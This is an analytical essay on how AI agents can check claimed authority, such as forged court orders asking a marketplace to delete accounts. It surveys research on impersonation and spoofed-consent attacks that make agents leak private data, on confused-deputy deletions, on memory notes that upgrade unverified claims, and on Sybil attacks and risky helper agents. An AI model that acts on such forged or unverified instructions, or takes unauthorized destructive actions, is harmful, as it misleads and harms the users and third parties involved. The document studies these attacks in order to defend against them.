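An agent can know the right checks and still not carry them out. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) used a program to search for instructions that would make an agent run these checks. They simulated three agents using mock email and messaging services. The first shared private information with the second, the defender, and the third, the attacker, tried to get it from the defender. Another model read the transcripts and alternately rewrote the attacker's instructions to extract more and the defender's to give away less.

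Their score reflects how much leaks and how quickly. It is 100% if everything leaks in the defender's first action and 0% if nothing leaks.

| Attacker | Defender | Average leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Has basic privacy instructions | 3.4% |
| Claims that the person has consented and that the matter is urgent | The same | 76.0% |
| The same | Requires explicit confirmation from the person | 2.5% |
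| Poses as the person and sends the confirmation | The same | 42.2% |
| The same | Verifies the sender at every step and contacts the person if necessary | 7.1% |

The fourth row shows the problem with a rule that only demands a document. Once the defender required consent, the attacker forged it crudely, sending it from its own email account. Zhang and Yang think this would never work on a human. That seems optimistic, given what Verizon sent to a man with a ProtonMail address.

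The final defence was a state machine, a fixed series of stages in which the agent could move on only after completing a particular check. This left the agent little room to trust a message because it sounded right. The defence also worked in 100 new scenarios, where the strongest adapted attack scored 4.9% against it, compared with 32.4% against the earlier defence.

However, this state machine existed only as text in the defender's instructions, so it worked only if the model followed them. Most of the simulations used GPT-4.1-mini. When Zhang and Yang gave the same instructions to the larger GPT-4.1, the impersonation attack scored zero. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the score fell only from 17.1% to 16.1%, and with Qwen3-32B it rose from 9.4% to 11.6%. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models cannot follow such detailed instructions.

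They also tried the impersonation attack on GPT-5.1 working in a real browser with a live Outlook account. It accepted obviously spoofed consent in three of five trials. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the failure also happens outside the simulation.

### Checks outside the model

If the model may skip a check, other software can carry it out. Leong, whose forged notices had varied effects on different models, also built two gates around the model. The first examined each record before the model saw it. A legitimate record carried a code computed from its contents and a secret key, along with a timestamp and a single-use number. The second gate controlled the deletion tool. It allowed a deletion only if the software had issued a token, which was limited to a particular folder and never shown to the model.

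Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the record had a code made with the wrong key, had been altered after signing, was 400 seconds old when the limit was 300, reused a number, or had no code. The first gate rejected all 750.

That result shows that the software works as designed, but it doesn't measure how well the design would withstand an intelligent opponent. A code either matches or it doesn't, and the gate rejected the bad records before any model read them, so the 150th trial of each kind was bound to end like the first. Instead of sending more bad codes, an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes tactics, might steal the key or exploit a difference between how one program checks a record and how another reads it. Leong lists both among the things the trials did not cover.

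A separate set of attacks did expose a mistake. The first gate accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, because the record's age was negative and so counted as fresh. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited this, and Leong has fixed it. Leong counted 473 attacks in this set, but only 33 tested the gate.

In the more worrying trials, a trusted program with a valid key signed a record whose text asked for a deletion, as might happen if the program copied an outsider's words into a note. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone else controls how it uses its real authority. When no token existed, the second gate blocked all 123 attempts to delete. When a token covered one temporary folder, the gate blocked all 83 attempts to delete anything outside it. Of these, 34 used a link inside the folder that pointed outside it, which a simpler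 check of the file's path would have allowed.

When the text contained an instruction to delete something inside the folder, the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials, and in 36 of 42 when Leong let the models write longer replies. The gates could not stop it because the signature was valid and the token covered the folder. They could check who had signed the request but not whether anyone with the right to decide had wanted the deletion.

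The marketplace could limit this harm by issuing narrow tokens. Its software might look up the order on the court's docket, compare the account number, and issue a token for deleting that one account. A confused or deceived agent could at worst delete an account that a court had ordered deleted. With a standing token for all accounts, the 31 deletions would ruin 31 sellers.

Two features of the prototype would not work for court orders. Its codes use a shared key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. That suits programs belonging to one company, but a court that gave its key to every marketplace would let each of them forge its orders, so courts need public-key signatures. The codes also protected only the agent's memory. A false instruction delivered as a tool result bypassed them, and a court notice in an inbox also arrives as a tool result.

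Strict checks can also block legitimate requests. In the sandbox, 120 of 150 authorised deletions went through. Allowing longer replies raised that to 144, so most of the failures came from the length limit. But in another test, which sorted requests by where they came from, full enforcement reduced successful attacks from 18.5% to zero and also blocked every legitimate request from a user or tool for a privileged action. A marketplace with that setting would refuse real court orders as well as forged ones.

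### New doubts about the mathematics

Public-key signatures rest on the assumption that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. AI systems gave cryptographers new reasons to examine this assumption on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of new standards meant to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. But the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three papers support the security of lattice systems.

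A separate warning, about cryptography already in use, matters more for the marketplace. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and that their guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers, but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

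Specialists have tried to guess which algorithms are involved. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined the list of algorithms that America's National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for. He concluded that elliptic curves of 256 bits, which protect many signatures and certificates, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred larger curves and keys in earlier guidance, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually recommends one algorithm from each family, and leaving out the others does not mean they are insecure.

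The joint statement fits Valsorda's reading, since it says the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. But the statement would also be true if the problem were in RSA, an older method that he thinks may be safe for now. As of 5 December, no one had confirmed which algorithms were affected.

If he is right, the damage to the marketplace's reasoning would be hard to see. A forger who computed the court's private key could sign any order, and it would pass all five steps. Computing the ministry's key would be worse, because the forger could then certify a false key for every court in the country. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable anchors remain. A court that switches to a stronger key gains little while agents still accept the old one, so the marketplace has to remove old anchors as well as add new ones.

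If someone breaks a signature algorithm in 2028, a signature dated 2024 no longer shows that an order existed in 2024, because a forger can choose the date. The court's register can still show that the order existed then. The register's website also relies on a certificate, which may have the same weakness, but exploiting it is harder than emailing a forged PDF because the forger would have to intercept the agent's connection while the agent was checking the register.

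In 1992, Lampson and colleagues described a fallback in case public-key methods failed. A trusted relay shares a separate secret key with each party and passes messages between them, labelling each message with its source. Codes based on shared keys, like those in Leong's prototype, don't depend on elliptic curves. However, the relay has to be online all the time, and anyone who broke into it could compromise the existing keys.

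Most institutions will replace their algorithms instead. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA for signatures, or 3,072-bit RSA or a 384-bit curve where ML-DSA is not yet possible. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urges organisations to keep pace with cryptography that is developing faster than they are used to. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Matishak and Martin report a 2031 deadline for signatures on the American government's most important systems. Courts may well take longer than AI companies. Until then, the agent will receive genuine orders signed with old algorithms, and it would be wise to look those orders up even when the signature verifies.

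## How the result of a check is lost between summaries, memory and other agents

The agent that looks up a court order may not be the one that acts on it. A marketplace might use one agent to read its mail, another to manage cases and a third to delete accounts. They pass the order along in summaries and stored notes, and a language model rewrites it each time. "The sender says a court authorised this" can become "a court authorised this", even though nobody has lied or checked the claim.

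In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe the general fault, in which a weakly supported claim gains credibility by crossing an interface that the system trusts, without any new evidence. Their argument is conceptual, but other researchers have since measured how often something like this happens.

### What summaries and notes leave out

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied how the result of a check is lost when there is no attacker. Hu gave language models messages in which one agent claimed that an action was authorised and a tag marked the claim as unverified. Some models summarised these messages for the next agent, and others compressed them into short notes for memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged 60 summaries and 250 notes without knowing which model had written them.

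| Model | Summaries that lost the unverified status | Memory notes that lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 of 12 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 12 | Not in the audit |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Not in the audit | 44% |

The status was missing from between 10% and 13% of the summaries, depending on the judge, and from between 36% and 90% of the memory notes, depending on the model that wrote them. Llama kept the status in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its notes, so a marketplace that tested only its agent's summaries could badly misjudge how well the agent's memory keeps the status. Hu also found that models deciding whether to approve risky actions generally approve more of them once the unverified status is gone.

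These are small models, and the judges were AI systems too. The two judges agreed on 56 of the 60 summaries, but a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked 75% of the same summaries as having lost the status. A marketplace that used a cheap model to detect this fault would get many false alarms.

Larger and newer models have the same problem. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user had stated it and in the other it came from a source the user had never endorsed, such as a third party's report. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned the histories into memory notes under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, the notes made at least some unendorsed claims look more authoritative than their source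 allowed. The remaining combination saved none of the unendorsed claims.

On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2% with their origin clear, and upgraded 17.8%. So when a model saved such a claim, it gave the claim too much authority about two-thirds of the time.

A summary can also keep the words of a warning but fail to warn the reader. Some of Hu's summaries stated the authorisation as the main point and mentioned only at the end that verification was not available. A reader might not connect the two. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a model writing to memory may also record a plan as something already done. For example, an agent that meant to search the court's register could write in its notes that it had already done so.

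### Keeping the status out of the model's hands

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, and having the approval step read that data directly. Hu did not build this system, but did test whether models preserve a structured status when they summarize. Llama-3.1-8B preserved a JSON status field in 10% of cases, but always preserved a status written in ordinary prose. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the field in 85% to 88% of cases and the prose in 20% to 25%. No format is safe if a model has to copy it, so ordinary software should copy the field instead.

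Zhan and colleagues tested stored labels of this kind. They gave seven models a memory note and a later task, and counted how often the models took an action that the source of the claim did not authorise.

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
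| The claim and a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim, labelled by the least trusted source in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Describing the source in words helped only a little, while a label prevented most of the errors without reducing useful work. The cautious labelling in the last row prevented the bad actions only because it blocked nearly all actions.

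The researchers had supplied the correct labels in that test. In a further test, a model worked out the labels itself from the conversation. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. This is a very good result, but the test covered only one combination of models. In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases when it had the claim and a correct label, so the tool that deletes accounts should check the label too. Labels also don't help when the agent never saved a genuine order.

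Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, built a fuller design. Each stored claim has a kind, which can be a description, an attribute, a preference, a rule or a permission, in rising order of how much it binds the agent. It also has an authority, the strongest kind that its source can establish. The software sets the authority from the channel on which the claim arrived and ignores what the text says about itself. A claim then counts only as the lower of the two:

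effective level = min(kind, authority)

An email that grants permission to delete an account is of the kind "permission", but because it is an outside document, it has only the authority of a description. The agent can therefore report what the email said but can't act on it as permission. If the agent combines several sources, the result takes the lowest authority among them, and only an explicit request from the person the agent serves can raise it.

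With GPT-5.6-terra, this design reduced the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.6%, and the agent became better at recalling what its user had asked it to remember. A rival defence blocked about as many attacks, but the agent using it recalled only 9.6% of those requests. Li and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the channel records.

The design needs an addition for court orders. A court is not the agent's employer, and its orders always arrive as outside text, so under these rules even a genuine order would always remain a description. The marketplace would have to decide in advance which checks can raise an order's status, and let the software that runs a check record the result.

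### One notice, three handoffs

Suppose an email with a court order to delete account 4471 arrives on Monday, when the court's register is offline. The mail agent summarises it for the case agent and mentions at the end that it could not confirm the order. The case agent saves a note in shared memory that a court has ordered the account's deletion. On Thursday the account agent searches the memory for outstanding orders, finds the note and deletes the account. The register has been back online since Tuesday, but the account agent has no reason to check it.

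Suppose the software that attempted the lookup also creates a record, and the record's reference number stays attached to the claim through all three handoffs. When the account agent tries to delete the account, the deletion tool opens the record, finds no completed check and refuses, even if the models' summaries are poor. The agent repeats the lookup and this time finds an order.

| Field | Record on Monday | Record on Thursday |
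|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A district court, according to the email | The district court, according to its register |
| Check performed | Register lookup failed because the site was offline | Register lookup succeeded, and the software retrieved the full order |
| Date of check | Monday, 10:14 | Thursday, 09:30 |
| Scope | The email demands deletion of account 4471 | The order covers three listings and does not mention the account |
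| Expiry | No action allowed until a check succeeds | Friday, 09:30, then look it up again |

The agent hides three listings and the seller keeps the account. Without the scope field, Thursday's lookup could have been harmful, because "order confirmed" would have seemed to support the deletion demanded in the email.

The expiry date applies to the check, not the order, because an appeal court can suspend an order the day after the agent checks it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that returns to a team with an accurate record of a hotel booking, after the team has replaced that booking with another. The paper's system tests separately whether a stored item is authorised, current, applicable to the task and traceable to its source.

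Their system did not consistently help on a benchmark where the memory already explicitly recorded which items had replaced others. This is encouraging for the marketplace, because it suggests that simple date and replacement fields provide much of the benefit. Their system helped more when an event made an old item useless without mentioning it, such as when a change of destination made a train recommendation useless. Similarly, if the seller transfers account 4471 to somebody else on Wednesday, the order's record will not change, and the agent has to notice that the order may no longer concern the account's owner.

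Merged claims are harder to label. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), researchers still lack labelling rules that work when claims are paraphrased or combined and don't restrict agents too much. If the case agent summarises forty orders and one is unconfirmed, the lowest-authority rule would label the whole summary unconfirmed. Keeping a separate record for each order avoids that, but it doesn't settle how to label a new conclusion the agent draws from two orders of different status, such as "this seller is a repeat offender".

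### When a helper's label decides

The account agent might also ask other agents whether the order is genuine. It then has to decide whose answer to follow, and it may know little about them beyond the names they display.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark for studying this choice. A coordinating agent cannot change any files itself, so it has to complete each task through four helper agents. One helper has a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page, and the other three work for the user. The researchers can change the identity a helper displays without changing the model behind it. The benchmark has 1,890 tasks, and 16 agent systems produced 27,826 valid runs.

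One kind of label indicated whether a helper belonged to the coordinator's own model family. The coordinator obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when these labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on the resulting action was smaller. The risky answer determined the action in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. The labels may not explain all of either difference, because the mix of helper models could also vary between the tasks being compared.

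When another helper's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the coordinator still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems. Even when the coordinator consulted all four helpers and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of these tasks, but the outcome followed it in only 25.0%.

With all four helpers consulted, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action and in 56.5% when it came afterwards.

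Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one coordinator, Minimax-M3, in three software frameworks. Hiding the helpers' identities helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measures, but the end-of-task harm score still rose slightly in two of the three frameworks. Forcing a check before each change gave mixed results and, in one framework, more than doubled the time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine made the final harm worse in all three frameworks, perhaps because it gave the coordinator more confidence in a label unrelated to the advice.

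The marketplace can use the first defence only in part. It can hide which model or vendor is behind a helper that reports on a court order, since the helper's evidence should be enough to judge the report, but it must name the court because an order has force only if the right body issued it.

### A faithful record of a poor check

Suppose the mail agent had replied to the suspicious email to ask whether the order was real, and the forger had said yes. The record would accurately show that the sender confirmed the order on Monday at 10:20, and it would reach the account agent intact, but the order would still be forged. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a paper on verifying changes to an agent's stored state, makes the same point about memory, that authentic evidence can record false information.

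The record should therefore name the check as well as the result. If it reads "sender confirmed by reply" instead of "verified", a later agent or a person can see the mail agent's mistake. A 2023 draft of W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a web standard for digitally checkable claims, warns that being able to verify a credential does not mean being able to evaluate whether its claims are true. It similarly lets issuers attach evidence to help the recipient judge those claims.

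A record can also make one check look like several. If the case agent reads that the sender confirmed the order and adds its own approval, the account agent may count two confirmations. Romanchuk and Bondar would count a search of the court's register as an observation, but not one model's endorsement of another's claim, however capable the endorsing model is. That is slightly too strict, because a second model might spot a mistake that the first one missed, such as a judge's title that the court does not use, and that can justify doubt about the order. But if the second model finds no mistake, that does not show that the court issued the order.

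Even a record of a bad check can be useful later. If the marketplace discovers that its mail agent has been asking senders to vouch for themselves, it can search the records for every action that relied on such a reply. It could then restore the hidden listings and release the frozen payouts.

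## Whether a community's conduct can show which authority is real

To look up an order or check its signature, an agent needs something it already trusts, such as the justice ministry's key or the court's web address. In an unfamiliar community it may have neither. Suppose the marketplace expands into a country where a commercial court, a traders' council and a "commerce tribunal" all issue decisions against sellers, and nobody can tell the agent which ones count. The agent could watch what happens after each decision. If banks, couriers and other shops drop the sellers the council rules against but ignore the tribunal's decisions, the agent has learned that people in this trade follow the council.

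The idea that a community's conduct can show which authority is real comes from Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which an institution has power only because buyers use its labels to decide whom to boycott. Some institutions can be identified only by such conduct. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell point out that a group's shared rules may exist only in what its members do, punish and believe. Their example is early bands of hunter-gatherers, who probably had no formal leaders and settled what was acceptable through discussion, mockery and criticism.

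### Rival chieftains in an orchard

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, turned this idea into a method. They simulated a village called Skymeadow, where people can harvest any of five fruits and everyone supposedly does better if they all pick the same one. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. The established villagers follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who departs from their custom. A newcomer, run by a language model, knows only that it should be a good citizen.

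Some newcomers had an added component, the normative module. Before each harvest it asks whether the villagers would criticise a given choice, and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to the chieftains whose views match the villagers' reactions, using the weighted majority algorithm, a standard way to combine advisers of unknown quality. In a simple version, every chieftain starts with a weight of 1 and loses half of it after each wrong prediction. With three chieftains, in a village that follows the one who favours apples, the weights might change like this:

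| Round | Newcomer picks | Villagers' reaction | Apple chieftain | Plum chieftain | Peach chieftain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plums | Criticism | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | Peaches | Criticism | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Apples | None | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After three rounds the apple chieftain outweighs the other two combined.

Sarkar and colleagues also state when it pays to go along with an institution. Let C* stand for criticising people according to the institution's labels, C′ for criticising them by any other standard, and v for what an agent can expect to gain or lose from all this criticism. The institution coordinates the group if, for every agent and every C′,

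v(C*, when everyone else uses C*) > v(C′, when everyone else uses C*)

Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The usual example is a traffic light, where a driver does best to stop at red because the other drivers are going on green. The condition does not depend on whether apples are a good crop or how the chieftain came to power. If everyone else followed the plum chieftain, the same inequality would favour plums.

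In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five villagers to learn from, newcomers with the module almost stopped picking apples. With only one villager they still picked some, which Sarkar and colleagues consider reasonable in so small a community. Newcomers without the module kept picking apples at a high rate, even though nobody else did and the villagers kept criticising them. In the second experiment, several chieftains competed and the villagers all followed one of them. Newcomers with the module picked that chieftain's crop at least 90% of the time in every setting, while those without it often failed to settle on that crop.

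These results are good, but the task was easy because the villagers never disagreed or lied and the newcomer chose from a short list of named chieftains. The researchers also ran each setting only three times. One transcript shows why it helps to watch what villagers do as well as listen to what they say. Four villagers repeatedly reject the chieftain's call for apples and cite the elders, who taught them to diversify the harvest, yet all four pick bananas in almost every round. An agent that relied on their words would have wrongly concluded that they obeyed the elders.

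### What models learn by watching

Models do much worse when they have to work out the rule. In the debates that Wynn and colleagues staged, newcomers with only a memory of past rounds got fewer than 30% of the exam questions right, because they rarely earned access to the others' reasoning. With an added component, the results depended heavily on the model inside it. Gemma 4 31B satisfied the hidden rule 68.5% of the time on average, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano did so about 35% of the time. Small changes in wording also mattered. With one design, Qwen obeyed a rule to begin each answer with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time when the word was "zorbax".

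The newcomers' written guesses show how they came to copy irrelevant habits. In one case the rule was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. The newcomer found it, but concluded that every answer also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", which were habits of individual agents. In another case the newcomer missed the real rule, a star, and settled on "velmish" alone. Some components were designed to look at which messages the group had refused. They copied fewer habits, but still copied some.

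An agent watching which orders people obey could likewise conclude that they obey blue letterhead, when they obey the district court that uses it. To tell the difference, the agent has to ask whether people would have obeyed the court's orders without the letterhead.

Newer models are better at this, though still unreliable. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as newcomers to a simulated café with an arbitrary rule, such as leaving only by the left door. Each model had 200 steps to work out the rule, and a red cross appeared on anyone who broke it. Claude Opus 5 then completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7%, so most of the difficulty was in finding the rule.

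Sol was also less prone to copying than the newcomers in the debates. The researchers took eight rules Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. Sol still scored perfectly on six of the eight. In one of the other two, it mistook the pauses for evidence of a queueing rule.

A more serious problem for recognising authority is that the models learned most from breaking a rule themselves, less from seeing others punished, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. Sol once concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that contradicted this, none of them punished, but revised its belief only when it was punished itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on new rules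 from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

The marketplace agent would need evidence of whether other people comply with a court. If it learned only from its own punishments, it would not discover that the court is real until the court held the marketplace in contempt. The orchard module suggests having ordinary software count who obeyed whose decisions, so that the model doesn't have to detect the pattern unaided.

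### Staged followers

Nobody in Skymeadow was trying to deceive the newcomer. But a rival seller who invents a commerce tribunal could also invent its followers, perhaps fifty new shops that each announce they have dropped a seller on the tribunal's orders. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists instilling norms among the possible aims of such attacks. Counting an institution's followers treats the number of agents as a signal, and the paper warns that Sybil attacks can overwhelm any process that does this.

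Researchers have measured how many committed agents it takes to change a population's behavior. In the naming game, pairs of agents try to say the same word and remember how recent attempts went, until everyone settles on one word. The experimenters then add committed agents, who always say a different word. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, overturning the convention required about 25% of a human group to be committed, and between 2% and 67% of an AI population, depending on the model.

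Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents in networks where a few had many contacts and most had few. In the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed was 35% when they had the fewest contacts, 16% when their positions were random, and 3% when they held the best-connected positions. The threshold also depends on which option is replacing which. In one population studied in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%.

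These figures are for interchangeable words, and a court with bailiffs is presumably harder to displace. But the rival seller only needs to control what one newcomer sees, not convert the whole community. Suppose the agent watches five shops at random and goes by what most of them do. If 40% of all shops are fake, most of its sample will be fake about 32% of the time. Watching 25 shops reduces that to about 15%. But if 60% are fake, the larger sample raises the risk from 68% to 85%. A longer history therefore protects a newcomer only while most of what it can see is genuine.

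Honest participants can spread a false claim by repeating what they have heard. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question, such as where a painter was born. When one of the ten kept asserting a false answer, 44.8% of the others gave it in private, compared with 0.6% when nobody did. With three such agents, the figure was 60.5%. The false answer also spread from one honest agent to the next. The questions were not about authority, but if the marketplace agent asked nine other agents whether the commerce tribunal was real, several sincere answers might all originate with one liar.

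An attacker who controls the place where the agent looks doesn't need fake accounts. Suppose the agent learns about local practice from a traders' forum, and the tribunal's backers take over its moderation. Every member may be a real trader, but the moderators can delete posts from those who ignored the tribunal and promote posts from those who obeyed. The forum then has the same advantage as the well-connected agents in Passaro and colleagues' networks. Reading more posts won't help, because the agent needs evidence that reaches it by a route the moderators don't control.

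Checking whether those who obey an authority lose anything by it also helps. A buyer who joins a boycott gives up trade, which is a sign of real support, and a bank that closes a profitable account after a ruling provides similar evidence. A new shop loses nothing by dropping a seller that shares its owner, and a post announcing the decision is even easier to produce. The agent could count only established businesses that lost something by complying. An attacker could still afford a few convincing losses, but not thousands.

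### A real court that people ignore

Watching a community's conduct can also lead an agent to dismiss a genuine institution. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a supplier who has won a small claims judgment against a retailer for unpaid bills and wants the money before delivering the next order. Suppose the retailer's agent has seen that large retailers in the area routinely ignore such judgments. Under the orchard method, the agent would give the court little weight and would not pay. But the judgment is still valid, and a bailiff may eventually enforce it.

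The agent in this case has watched the wrong people. On Hart's account, a court's judgments are law because officials treat them as law, whether or not debtors do. To assess a court, the agent should therefore check whether appeal judges, bailiffs and land registries act on its decisions. A traders' council has no such officials, so the conduct of ordinary traders is most of the available evidence.

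Widespread disobedience can also mean opposite things. The essay stresses that even formal law depends on police, prosecutors and presidents choosing to follow it, so a country where they ignore court orders is losing the rule of law. It also argues that when a government exceeds its legal powers, ordinary people's refusal to cooperate is an important protection for democracy. An agent that only counts who complied would see much the same thing in both cases and give the institution less weight. It can tell the cases apart only by finding out what the institution ordered and whether it had the power to do so.

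If many agents used this method, they could weaken a court. Each agent that ignored a judgment would give the next agent more evidence that people ignore the court's judgments, and a temporary lapse in compliance could become permanent. The method would also give a high weight to a criminal gang whose orders everyone obeys out of fear. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents with this ability might also choose or manipulate institutions for antisocial ends.

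### A trusted name on a forged order

Even a perfect observer would learn only that people follow an institution. That is useful evidence about authorization, because it helps to show whose decisions count in the community, but it doesn't show that a particular message came from that institution. Ten years of obedience to the district court, for example, are no evidence that the court sent Monday's email. Forgery was impossible in Skymeadow because the simulation itself delivered each chieftain's announcement. If a villager could have given the newcomer a forged note from the trusted chieftain, the module's high weight for that chieftain would have made the note more persuasive.

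The agent could watch how others respond to the particular ruling, which works best when the ruling is addressed to many people at once. If a regulator bans a toy, other shops should stop selling it within days, so the notice is suspect if every competitor still sells the toy a week later. An order to one marketplace about one seller's account requires no action from anyone else, so the agent learns nothing from the lack of a response.

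Timing is also a problem. A genuine ban has no effect if every agent waits for the others to act. But if each agent acts as soon as a few others have, a forger only has to deceive the first few, and the rest will take their mistakes for confirmation.

### The traces of a public ruling

Publicity is better evidence that a ruling is real than obedience is, because a public ruling leaves traces even where nobody has to act on it. The court enters it in a register that the agent can check, the losing party knows about it, lawyers discuss it, a newspaper may report it, and an appeal creates a file in another court. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that people already rely on press reports, legal advisers and colleagues to learn how institutions have decided. A forger can produce a convincing order without help but would find it much harder to plant matching traces in all these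 places.

The absence of traces can therefore be strong evidence that an order is forged. Suppose a local newspaper, a legal news service and the seller's own website each have an 80% chance of mentioning a real order against a large seller within a week, and a 2% chance of mentioning a forged one. If the three are independent, the absence of any mention is about 118 times as likely with a forged order as with a real one. If all three copy the same news agency, they count as one source, and the ratio falls to about five.

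Independence matters just as much when the agent does find traces. A forger can send the false order to a small news site, and twenty others may copy the story. The agent should ask how each source learned of the ruling. A reporter who attended the hearing is a separate source, and so is a seller who complains about losing. The seller's complaint is especially good evidence because admitting to a judgment that doesn't exist would go against the seller's interest.

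Many genuine rulings leave few public traces. Newspapers seldom report small claims judgments, a platform may tell only the affected user about a moderator's decision, and a sealed order is supposed to stay out of public view. A forger can exploit this by marking a fake order confidential, so that the agent expects to find no trace of it. The agent then has to verify the order by checking a signature or calling the court.

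## When a claimed ruling should bind the agent

Sometimes the marketplace agent will receive a court notice that it cannot check at once. The register may be offline, the clerk's office may be closed for the weekend, or the case may be sealed. The agent still has to decide what happens to the seller's account in the meantime. The case for leaving the account alone rests on a short argument:

1. The agent's reason to defer to a court lies in what the court decided. A text that merely resembles a decision does not supply that reason.
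2. Anyone who can write to the agent can copy the features that make a text resemble a court's decision.
3. So the text alone cannot settle whether the court issued it.
4. An unverified ruling is therefore a reason to investigate, and does not bind the agent.

A genuine order is valid in law before anyone has checked it, so the last step of the argument is about what the agent should do in the meantime. In American federal courts, an injunction can bind people who act together with the defendant once they have actual notice of it, even without formal delivery. An agent that waits for verification may therefore be helping to breach a real order, and the argument for waiting has to be strong enough to justify that risk.

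### What the agent defers to

Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why anyone should let another's decision replace their own judgment. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator weighs the reasons on each side, and the decision is meant to replace those reasons. Someone who weighed the decision alongside them would count the same reasons twice. Raz holds that people should normally treat an authority's decisions this way if they act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by judging for themselves.

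A court that has heard the seller and examined the handbags may well pass that test, since the agent has done neither. If the order is forged, nobody has weighed the reasons, and an agent that sets aside its own judgment to follow the order is deferring to the competitor who forged it.

Buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model of coordination support only a standard that serves their own interests, and a forger's labels serve the forger. Their theory therefore doesn't seem to support following a forged ruling, even though marketplaces that all received and believed one would delete the account together, just as they would after a real one. Each forgery that comes to light also makes people less willing to act on the next real ruling.

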